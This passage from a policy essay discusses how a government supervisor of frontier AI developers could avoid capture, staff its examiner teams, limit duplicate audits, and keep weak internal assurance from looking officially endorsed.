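Wills concedes that supervisors may become too deferential to developers, especially when developers can pay much higher salaries. Relying on internal assurance would increase that risk, because examiners would learn about the company largely from its own staff. Bank and nuclear regulators rotate their examiners, restrict the jobs they may take afterwards, and compare how several firms handle the same problem. The United States has perhaps three to six frontier developers, so examiners would soon run out of places to rotate to. Comparing developers would still work, as would requiring examiners to run some tests themselves, whatever they think of the auditors.

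The cost of staffing a supervisor looks manageable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size at three to six AI developers would need between 45 and 120 people, and the developers could pay for them through fees, as banks often do. Finding people with the right skills would be much harder. That difficulty is the best argument for relying on internal assurance at all, although judging someone else's tests also takes skilled people.

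Overlapping reviews would also burden developers, whose safety staff would have to answer questions from internal auditors, outside auditors and examiners. Relying on internal assurance could reduce this duplication for routine controls, but some duplication is worthwhile for dangerous capabilities.

The hardest objection to answer is that a supervisor's acceptance could make weak internal checks look official, and customers and legislators might then worry less than they should. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its scope, its level of assurance and anything the company refused to show. As an example, they give the conclusion that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion is suitably cautious, but a press release could easily shorten it to say that the model had passed its audit. A supervisor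 could discourage this by publishing which tests it had done itself and which it had accepted from the developer, even if it had to keep the results secret.
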